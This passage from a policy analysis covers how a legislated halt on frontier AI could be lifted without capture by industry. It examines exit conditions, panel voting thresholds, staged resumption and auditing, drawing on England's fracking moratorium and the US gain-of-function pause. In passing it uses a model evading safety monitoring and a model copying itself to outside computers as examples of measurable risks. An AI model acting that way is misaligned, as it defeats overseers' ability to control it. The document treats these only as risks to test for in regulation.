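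If a wider halt depended on the NSA's advice, secrecy might prevent the people best able to tell a panel that the agency was wrong from speaking. Some of the leading cryptographers at American companies are foreigners, and 杨 reports a concern that the government could classify their discoveries and bar them from seeing their own work. A panel should give these cryptographers a protected way to testify. It should also ask the NSA how long a Chinese laboratory would need to find the weaknesses without stealing anything.

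## Writing the conditions and voting rules for lifting a halt

Even a panel with independent members, honest evaluators and a good estimate of China's progress may not know what would justify lifting a halt. If the statute allows development to resume "when it is safe", whoever defines "safe" makes the decision. The wording of the conditions and the number of votes required both affect how much pressure a halt can withstand.

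### Exit conditions and who can bend them

An exit condition is the event or finding that allows a halt to end. The table compares four kinds.

| Exit condition | Who could bend it to end the halt early | Who could bend it to prolong the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Developers that employ or fund the scientists, advertisers | A few scientists who withhold agreement, whoever words the poll |
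| A new safety law | Lobbyists who draft a weak law | Any 41 senators |
| A fixed date | Nobody needs to, since companies can wait | Legislators who extend it |
| Measurable tests | Whoever sets the pass mark, developers who train for the test | Evaluators who keep adding tests |

The best-known example of the first kind is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the statement calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The wording suits a public appeal, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it. But the signatories don't all describe it as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell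 said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

The statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree, as a legal test would have to. A survey of everyone who publishes on frontier AI would include many employees of developers. Still, this condition offers some protection against industry pressure. Tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, because doubt delayed regulation. Under a consensus condition, doubt prolongs the halt, so developers would have to manufacture agreement, which is harder. However, a small group of sceptics could prolong the halt after the danger had passed.

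Measured public support depends on who runs the poll. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone outside the 5 per cent. An industry pollster could find an equally large majority against a halt by asking whether America should stop looking for cures for cancer. A statute that relies on public support should set the question, the pollster and the required majority before the halt begins.

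Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill would instead require new legislation to lift the halt. Under the U.S. Senate text, companies could not build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed laws ensuring that the government reviews and approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Affected communities would also get a veto. One of the new laws would have to expressly end the moratorium, so a company could not persuade a court that a weak safety law had already ended it.

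The rest of the list would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium and ignore every condition. The list would still give opponents of repeal a public standard to cite, but the standard is so demanding that members who wanted to lift the moratorium could dismiss it as unrealistic. The list also mixes AI safety with union jobs and electricity bills. Companies could win over unions and local officials with generous terms on jobs and bills, and get a weak safety review in return. Supporters might answer that a halt would never pass without support from unions and local communities.

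The bill's definition of a data centre is more careful. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with certain power or cooling equipment. It also treats adjoining sites under one owner as a single site, so a company couldn't avoid the definition by splitting a large data centre into two smaller ones next to each other. But the bill does not define "at scale", so a company with several 19-megawatt sites in different towns could argue that none of them is covered. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which might slow a rival that depends on American chips.

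Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 24 June 2026 with nine co-sponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Noor considered the Senate bill highly unlikely to pass, but reported that towns and counties in several states had passed their own temporary bans (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

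A fixed date leaves nothing to interpret, but it has no connection with safety. Companies could design their next models, buy chips and be ready to start training on the day the halt ended. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, followed by conditions written by a new organisation founded when the period starts. The organisation would know more than the negotiators did at the start, but it would write the conditions when memories of the original danger had faded and lobbying was probably at its strongest. The proposal would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and a government that believed the race claim might count a rival's progress as one. A national statute could set minimum conditions at the outset and let the panel tighten them by a simple majority but loosen them only by a larger one.

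The details of measurable tests are easy to manipulate, even though such tests look the most objective. Suppose development may resume once a model evades monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and a developer reports 50 tests without a failure. A model that evaded monitoring 5 per cent of the time would still pass 50 tests in a row about 8 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>50</sup>). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. The rules should therefore set the number of tests as well as the pass mark, and require the exact tests to be kept secret so that developers can't train for them.

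### The English fracking moratorium

England has tried a condition based on scientific evidence. Fracking, pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas or oil, can cause earthquakes. On 26 August 2019 the company Cuadrilla caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor in Lancashire, the largest that fracking had caused in Britain, according to DrillOrDrop's *Fracking moratorium* (2022). It was the second time Cuadrilla's tremors had led to a halt. Ministers had imposed the first halt in 2011 and lifted it in December 2012, the year they introduced a "traffic light" system that stopped work when tremors passed a set size.

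The second halt began in November 2019, after the regulator found that nobody could accurately predict the probability or size of such tremors. It was to last "until compelling new evidence is provided", according to the UK government's *Government ends support for fracking*. Three weeks later, the Conservative manifesto set what sounds like a stricter test, promising not to support fracking "unless the science shows categorically that it can be done safely". Neither text named anyone to judge the evidence. The halt was a policy rather than a law. Ministers announced a presumption against granting consents but promised to consider each application on its merits.

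The condition held at first. In November 2020 the regulator found the industry's evidence on earthquakes insufficient. Thirty senior Conservative MPs and peers called for an end to the halt on 12 February 2022, but the government was still refusing on 23 February, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine. In April, with gas prices high, the government asked the British Geological Survey to review the new science, and the survey reported on 5 July.

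Liz Truss became prime minister in September and announced on the 8th that the moratorium would end. The government published the report only on 22 September, the day it formally lifted the halt. The report, *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic* (Baptie, Segou and colleagues, 2022), describes some progress in detecting hidden faults but concludes that forecasting large earthquakes remains a scientific challenge. It took no position on whether to lift the halt, as the British Geological Survey's *Scientific report published* (2022) points out.

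The business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that the war had made home-produced gas more important and that "tolerating a higher degree of risk and disturbance" was in the national interest, according to DrillOrDrop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022). He based his decision on these arguments rather than on the evidence condition. A minister may reasonably reconsider a halt when the benefits of an activity rise, but the moratorium's terms concerned only earthquakes, so he had to set them aside. Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute, a climate-policy centre, said the decision did not seem to be based on the evidence in the report.

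The industry drew the opposite lesson from the report. Its trade body, UKOOG (2022), emphasised the finding that Britain needed more data and offered to help collect it. Rees-Mogg also wanted more exploratory sites to improve the evidence. This argument suited the companies, but the problem is real, because a halt that demands new evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it. The British Geological Survey agreed that more borehole measurements would improve risk assessment.

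A halt on frontier AI would have the same problem, because tests on small models may not reveal how larger ones behave. The statute could allow a few closely supervised training runs for safety research. Developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary development as safety research, so each project should need the panel's approval, and the panel should forbid commercial use of the resulting models.

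Truss had also promised that fracking would need local consent. When an MP asked how communities would show their consent, Rees-Mogg replied that companies should offer "packages that will make what they are proposing look attractive". He later ruled out local referendums and suggested that the companies could canvass support door to door, which would have meant that they collected the evidence of public support for their own projects.

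Truss resigned on 20 October, the day after a chaotic parliamentary vote on fracking. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on his second day in office, five weeks after Rees-Mogg lifted it. The new business secretary, Grant Shapps (2022), again required "compelling new evidence". The government could lift and restore the halt easily because neither step needed a vote in Parliament.

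The halt on fracking was still in force in September 2026 but had not been made law. Campaigners at Friends of the Earth worry that a future government could easily end it (*Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent*). A bill that aims to block fracking permanently had only its first reading on 4 November (Holder, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill*).

*Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (Hayhurst, 2026) reports that companies have been seeking permission for smaller fracking operations at three English sites. The moratorium applies only to operations that use more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 in total. Claire Young, a Liberal Democrat MP, called fluid volume "an arbitrary measure" and wants the law to define fracking by its purpose and effects. The energy minister, Martin McCluskey, said there was no clear evidence that the smaller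 operations cause tremors people can feel, which, if true, makes the current limit sensible.

For frontier AI, a limit on training operations would go out of date sooner, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The panel should be able to lower such a limit quickly. Raising it would exempt some models from the halt, so it should require as many votes as lifting the halt.

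### Repeated attempts

A developer that loses a vote can try again, and it only needs to win once. Suppose frontier AI is still too dangerous and a panel has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly lifting the halt at each review. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken lift in *n* reviews is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. For a panel that meets every three months, that is 34 per cent after one year (four reviews) and 72 per cent after three years (twelve reviews).

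Real reviews are not independent. If the same members look at the same evidence each time, they will probably reach the same conclusion, and the total risk could stay close to 10 per cent. But the risk could also rise from one review to the next, because lobbyists learn which arguments failed, members friendlier to industry replace those who leave, and a developer can time its application for when the public wants growth or fears a rival.

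On the same assumptions, reviewing the halt once a year would reduce the risk over three years from 72 to 27 per cent. But if frontier AI became safe just after a review, everyone would wait almost a year for the next one. The statute could allow an earlier review if an independent evaluator, rather than a developer, certified that important new evidence had appeared. Every application should include the panel's earlier refusals and explain what has changed since.

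### How many votes to require

Suppose three members of a panel of nine will vote to lift the halt whatever the evidence shows, perhaps because of ties that the conflict-of-interest rules missed. Suppose also that the halt should continue, but each of the other six members has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging the evidence and voting to lift it, independently of the rest. A majority of five then needs only two of those six votes. There is a 12 per cent chance that none of the six votes to lift (0.7<sup>6</sup>) and a 30 per cent chance that exactly one does (6 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>5</sup>), so the panel has a 58 per cent chance of lifting the halt by mistake. If the rule requires six votes, that chance falls to 26 per cent.

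A high threshold also blocks some correct decisions to resume. The table also includes cases where resuming would be right and each unbiased member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising it.

| Votes needed to lift | Mistaken lift, three always vote to lift | Correct lift, three always vote to lift | Correct lift, no biased members | Correct lift, three always vote to keep the halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
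| 5 | 58% | 99% | 90% | 42% |
| 6 | 26% | 93% | 73% | 12% |
| 7 | 7% | 74% | 46% | 0% |

Requiring six votes does little harm if the biased members favour lifting the halt. If they oppose it, all six of the other members would have to agree, which would take more than eight reviews on average. Even without biased members, a panel that met twice a year would take about a month and a half longer, on average, to approve a correct resumption with six votes than with five. The hypothetical developer that loses 2 billion dollars a month would lose about 3 billion in that time.

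Removing the biased members prevents more mistaken lifts than raising the threshold. A panel of nine unbiased members, each with a 30 per cent chance of error, would mistakenly lift the halt only 10 per cent of the time if it voted by simple majority. Repeated reviews also raise the risk. If three of the nine members always vote to lift and six votes are required, four independent reviews carry a 69 per cent chance of a mistaken lift, which is higher than the chance from a single simple-majority review by the same panel.

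The figures probably overstate how well high thresholds work. Members of a real panel hear the same witnesses and listen to one another, so one persuasive but wrong presentation could win over several of them at once.

The ban on commercial whaling shows the benefit and the risk of requiring a large majority to lift a halt. The International Whaling Commission adopted the ban in 1982, and lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes. In 2006 pro-whaling countries won a 33 to 32 vote to declare the ban no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal effect. On the other hand, the commission accepted a scientific method for setting cautious catch limits in 1994 and never used it. Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019. An AI company can't withdraw from a national statute, but it could move its work abroad or ask Congress to abolish a panel that seemed unable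 to approve lifting the halt.

Requiring six votes from a nine-member panel to lift an industry-wide halt is reasonable, as long as whoever appoints the panel screens out committed opponents of AI development as carefully as they screen out people with ties to developers.

### What happens if nobody decides

The statute must also say what happens if the panel can't reach a decision. If the halt lasts until someone lifts it, developers have to win a vote, but if it expires by default, as the offshore drilling ban did, they only have to block renewal. For example, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994 for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although polls found that most Americans wanted it to continue and President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal.

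A voting threshold has the opposite effect when the halt ends by default. If the halt expires unless six of the nine members vote to renew it, and three always vote against, the other six must all vote to renew. If each of the six has a 30 per cent chance of error, they would let a necessary halt lapse 88 per cent of the time. A legislator who copied the six-vote rule into a statute with an expiry date could therefore weaken the halt while appearing to strengthen it.

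Empty seats have a similar effect. If lifting the halt takes six votes, each empty seat makes lifting it harder, so senators who want the halt to continue could refuse to confirm new members. If renewing the halt takes six votes, a president who wants development to resume could leave seats unfilled. Alternates chosen in advance would protect against both tactics.

The best argument for an expiry date is that a halt can continue after the reasons for it have gone, and officials who fear blame may never review it. A halt that lasts until lifted can meet most of this objection if the panel must vote by a fixed date every year. If the panel missed the date, the halt would continue, but the evaluators' reports would automatically become public, except for details that would help an attacker. Neither side could then be sure of gaining from delay.

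### Staged resumption and the power to reimpose a halt

A panel could lift the halt in stages. It could first let developers train one new generation of models without selling them, then let a limited number of customers use them, and later permit general sale. Each decision would be worth less to a developer than a complete end to the halt, so developers would have less reason to spend heavily on lobbying over any one of them. The panel would also learn something at each stage. But developers would hire staff and sign contracts as soon as the first stage began, which would make it harder for the panel to refuse the second.

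Baptie and colleagues' review of fracking recommends leaving enough space between amber and red limits for operators to change course before they have to stop. For AI, a model that evaded monitoring once in 1,000 tests might trigger extra checks, and one that did so ten times might stop the stage. The review also notes that some forecasting methods ignore earthquakes that happen after pumping ends. AI failures may be delayed too, so each stage should last long enough to reveal them.

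Requiring six votes at every stage would be too strict. Even a panel with no biased members, voting independently on three stages, would refuse at least one correct step 61 per cent of the time. Requiring six votes for the first stage and five for the others would be more sensible.

At each stage, the panel should publish an explanation of how the evidence meets each condition. If it lifts the halt for some other reason, such as a rival's progress, it should say so publicly. Rees-Mogg's statement on fracking was at least clear about this, so critics could compare his reasons with the British Geological Survey's report. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules or transparency. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. Those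 measures restricted particular models rather than halting development, but if officials end any restriction without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the risk has fallen or lobbying has succeeded.

Written reasons can also give a court something to review. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it had not adequately explained why. But officials can write good reasons for a decision they made on other grounds, so members who disagree should publish their dissents. A journalist or a court can learn from a dissent which test the majority ignored. Publishing names could let a company check whether a member it hoped to reward had voted as it wanted. The ban on later payments from companies reduces that danger, and on a panel of nine the names would probably leak anyway.

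The panel also needs the power to reimpose the halt, since otherwise a mistaken lift could last until Congress passed a new law. Five votes should be enough to reimpose it, one fewer than to lift it, but only after an evaluator reports a specified event, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers. Without that requirement, opponents of AI could call for a new halt every month, and a developer could do the same just before a competitor's launch. The statute should also rule out compensation for companies whose work is halted again. After Sunak restored the fracking moratorium, the company IGas hinted at legal action, and fear of a large payout could make a panel hesitate to reimpose a halt.

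A new halt can stop training and sales, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Permission to release downloadable models should therefore come last, after developers have run the same models for a long period on their own computers, where they could still switch them off.

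## Checking whether a decision to lift was captured

Developers gain from any decision to lift a halt, and some will have lobbied for it, so critics will probably allege capture even when the decision is sound. An auditor can start with the panel's published reasons and dissents, but also needs a standard of proof, because one side may see capture in facts that the other considers innocent.

### What counts as proof

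Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture from weak capture and ask for three things from anyone who claims either. The claimant should state what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this change and acted effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

The statement of the public interest has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that auditors could take it from the statute. In the previous section's example, the statute required a model to evade monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, which 50 tests could not show. If the panel lifted the halt after those 50 tests, the decision would have moved in the developer's favour. To prove capture, the auditor would still need something like an email in which the developer asked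 for 50 tests, followed by a staff draft that adopted the number. The decision would be just as bad but not captured if the staff had already chosen 50 because they were short of computing time.

Industry approval of a decision is weak evidence that the decision was captured. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An industry can benefit by coincidence, because officials made a mistake, or because the policy also serves the public.

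Private letters can also be misleading evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would come to side with the railways. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested observer expected. Similarly, an AI lobbyist's message boasting that the panel was sure to side with the industry would not prove that the panel had been captured.

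The law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* why influence is hard to demonstrate. An auditor can observe lobbying but not what the regulator would have decided without it. Whether the industry gained also depends on which alternative the outcome is compared with. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than with no rule.

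Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture. It excludes cultural capture, for instance, unless companies deliberately brought it about. With frontier AI, missing a bad decision could be very harmful, so an auditor should report separately on whether the decision met the statute's conditions and, if it did not, whether the industry was responsible. A failure to meet the conditions is reason enough to reconsider the decision, even if nobody proves capture.

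### Six indicators and how they mislead

Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no agreed warning signs of capture. The table lists six signs that an auditor of a halt could look for, mostly in records that the safeguards in earlier sections would create.

| Indicator | What it might reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance of meetings | Developers had far more of the panel's time than anyone else | Technical inspections take many meetings, and chance conversations leave no record |
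| Text copied from submissions | A developer's draft became the panel's rule | Both may have copied the statute |
| Waivers granted | Officials seated members despite their financial stakes | A low number may mean that members hid their stakes |
| Vote recounted without conflicted members | Those members decided the outcome | They might have voted the same way without their ties |
| Criteria changed late | Someone lowered the pass mark after seeing the results | New evidence may have justified the change |
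| Evaluators overruled without reasons | The panel wanted a particular answer | The reasons may be secret, and published reasons may be pretexts |

The recount reversed the result in the Vioxx case, but a recount can understate influence. If a conflicted member persuaded two colleagues during the discussion, removing that member's vote would still leave the colleagues' votes in the count.

An auditor would learn more by listing what each party asked for and checking which requests changed the panel's conditions than by counting how often the decision mentions a company's comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies often acknowledge comments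 to build a record they can defend in court. Counting changes could also mislead, because a developer that won 30 small corrections might have gained less than an advocacy group that won one extra safety test.

An auditor who looks for six warning signs will usually find at least one, even in an honest decision. If each sign had a 20 per cent chance of appearing in an honest decision, independently of the others, at least one would appear 74 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>), and three or more about 10 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore decide in advance what counts as unusual, and compare the decision to lift with earlier votes to keep the halt. If developers also had four times as many meetings as their critics before those earlier votes, the imbalance does little to explain the decision to lift.

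Suitable auditors are also hard to find. Carpenter thinks inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, have the right investigative powers but may be too busy. Universities have the time, but they increasingly depend on money from companies and the government. A halt statute could fund the audit in advance and give the auditor access to drafts, calendars and messages, which a university team would otherwise struggle to get.

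### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Two large studies of the AI industry's influence came out in 2026. One of them, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and research, and ways of getting round the law, such as disregarding or misinterpreting rules on privacy and copyright. Forty-nine of the articles also contained arguments used to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

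The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection that they and their colleagues had gathered, and used them to test the list. They took another 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, after narrowing a search that had returned more than 24,000 results. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any case they could not agree on.

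The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24 per cent of the researchers' articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters ones. These figures measure what journalists reported and researchers saved, so they can't show how common lobbying is.

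The researchers found at least one capture mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, or 85 per cent. A method that finds signs of capture in so many ordinary news reports on AI regulation may not separate capture from normal politics very well. A company that exaggerates its product in public meets, at most, part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody has shown that a policy changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. An auditor could still use the list of mechanisms to check, for example, whether a developer had explicitly threatened to move its investment abroad.

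Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that people send to regulators. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and files without usable text. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited.

They expected that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical information, but found little sign of this in the comments. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from companies. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Organisations of every kind commonly cited their own work, but 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were companies.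 When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review.

This design has an advantage over the study of news articles because it compares companies with everyone else who commented. But it measures citations, and a developer can supply decisive evidence without citing anything, for instance by describing its own unpublished tests. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, which found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. The researchers also removed reports that commenters had attached to their submissions, so if a developer had overwhelmed a regulator with thousands of pages of test logs, the study would probably have missed them.

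Tran and colleagues also could not test whether any of the evidence changed a decision, partly because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. Their results are a good reason not to assume that companies dominate written comments, but they don't rule out information capture through private meetings or through control of the models that everyone else wants to study. An auditor of a halt could go further by applying the same method to the panel's records, including attachments, and tracing which evidence appears in the final reasons.

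### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government's pause on funding for some gain-of-function virus research, from October 2014 to December 2017, is a good case for a complete audit because its end is well documented and still disputed. Gain-of-function experiments give a microorganism new or stronger abilities. In 2012 two teams published experiments showing how to make a dangerous bird flu virus spread between mammals. Critics feared that such work could cause a pandemic, and defenders thought it could help prevent one. In 2014 workers at a federal laboratory mishandled live anthrax and others found forgotten vials of smallpox, which renewed safety concerns.

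On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy, according to an NIH statement that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes. That condition set no standard for how safe the research had to become.

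The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, led the process. It commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and an ethics paper, and held two public symposia with the National Academies, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. It recommended an extra review before funding, a transparent advisory body to keep examining the policy, and ways to oversee research regardless of who funded it.

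The White House issued guidance in January 2017. On 19 December the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, published a framework for reviewing risky projects, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the framework, a group of experts from across the department considers eight criteria, including whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

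### Whose interest the decision served

The scientists and NIH had the most obvious interest in whether this pause ended. The scientists wanted to continue their experiments, and NIH had paid for such work and had its reputation to protect. No company stood to make billions from the end of the pause. Carpenter and Moss allow for such cases, because their definition of capture still works if "industry" is replaced with "interest".

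The board's report is a reasonable benchmark for what the public interest required, since the board published it 19 months before the decision. Its weakness is that NIH managed the board and paid for the risk assessment. An auditor could add a second benchmark from GAO, which says effective oversight of rare but far-reaching dangers requires an overseer that is "structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees". GAO has applied the same test to nuclear safety.

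The decision followed the board's main recommendation by creating an extra review. It was stricter than the pause in one respect, because the framework covers any pathogen that meets its definition, whereas the pause covered only three kinds of virus. The board had also wanted privately funded research to be covered. The decision left it out, but the department may have needed new powers from Congress to include it, so the omission is only weak evidence of capture.

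The funder's role is better evidence. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), NIH's own programme officials decide which proposals fall under the framework. If they think one doesn't, the department's experts never see it. The experts' advice isn't binding, so NIH can fund a project they advise against. GAO found that the department had set no standard for when a project is "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen, which left room for inconsistent judgements.

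By September 2022 the experts had reviewed only three proposals in nearly five years. Two were projects that the pause had stopped, and both went ahead. NIH funded the third after the researchers changed their methods to avoid creating an enhanced pathogen. Three is far fewer than the 21 projects affected by the pause. NIH may have referred too few proposals, or scientists may have stopped proposing experiments that would attract a review. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that changing policies had discouraged even some lower-risk studies.

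NIH also had a lot of influence over what the pause covered. Emails released to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know show that an informal committee of NIH scientists gave guidance on which proposals counted as gain-of-function research, according to the group's article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Several committee members held senior posts under Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious-disease institute. The New York Times reported that NIH made exceptions for ten of the 21 projects before the pause ended. Some of those exceptions may have been sensible, but each one partly lifted the pause without a decision by anyone outside the agency.

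### Whether the funder acted to get its way

NIH's leaders had publicly supported the research. In December 2011 Fauci, the vaccine researcher Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, then NIH's director, wrote "A flu virus risk worth taking" in The Washington Post. But they wrote it almost three years before the pause, so it can't show that they influenced the terms on which the pause ended. An auditor also has to check such evidence carefully. Gounder, in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, found that a sentence Senator Rand Paul had attributed to the article at a hearing was not in it, though it was a fair paraphrase of a different document.

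Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, made a more direct accusation in 2012, when he complained that officials had arranged a board meeting on the bird flu papers to produce the outcome they wanted. If he was right, that suggests NIH was willing to steer the board. But his complaint was about a decision on whether to publish two papers, and the board had many new members by 2016.

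The available evidence doesn't show who decided that NIH should choose which projects went to review. The decision could be innocent, since NIH already reads every application it might fund and has the scientists to understand them. Drafts of the framework written between January and December 2017 could help settle the question. If the department first proposed an independent gatekeeper and NIH asked for the job instead, the case for capture would be much stronger. An auditor should also find out who proposed the exemptions for virus surveillance and vaccine development.

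Critics took part throughout the process, which counts against capture. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and one of the best-known critics, told CIDRAP that the framework was "a small step forward". He approved of its definition of the riskiest research but thought scientists could easily satisfy the rule about safer alternatives by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment would answer with certainty. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, praised the extra review but objected to the exemption for surveillance. He would also have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended.

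Researchers who had lost funding saw the decision differently. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the 2012 studies, planned to propose experiments that his team couldn't do during the pause. Paul Duprex, another virologist, was pleased that scientists had some clarity after years of uncertainty. Undark later reported that scientists whose work might fall under the rules called the review slow, opaque and restrictive. Their complaints suggest that scientists didn't design the framework for their own convenience, although an interest group can win the most important point and still dislike the rest.

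### The verdict

Weak capture by the funding agency is possible, on a scale of unlikely, possible, probable and proven. The public interest benchmark is reasonable, and NIH's control over referrals falls short of it. NIH also had a motive and took part at every stage. But there is no good evidence that its leaders pressed for this control or that the department would have chosen differently without them, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's full standard.

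Strong capture is unlikely. The framework added a review by people outside the funding agency, and even its critics preferred that to having none. The decision was a large gain for scientists compared with the pause, because funding could resume, but it left them with an extra obstacle compared with the rules before 2014. Coglianese's point about choosing a comparison applies here, so an auditor should report both comparisons.

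A conflict like NIH's can be remedied without proving capture. In March 2025 members of Congress introduced two bills to create an independent board that would review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research, according to GAO. The board would take the final decision away from the funder, but someone would still have to decide which projects it reviewed. A halt on frontier AI could have the same weakness if the officials who paid for a military AI programme also decided which of its training runs the halt covered.
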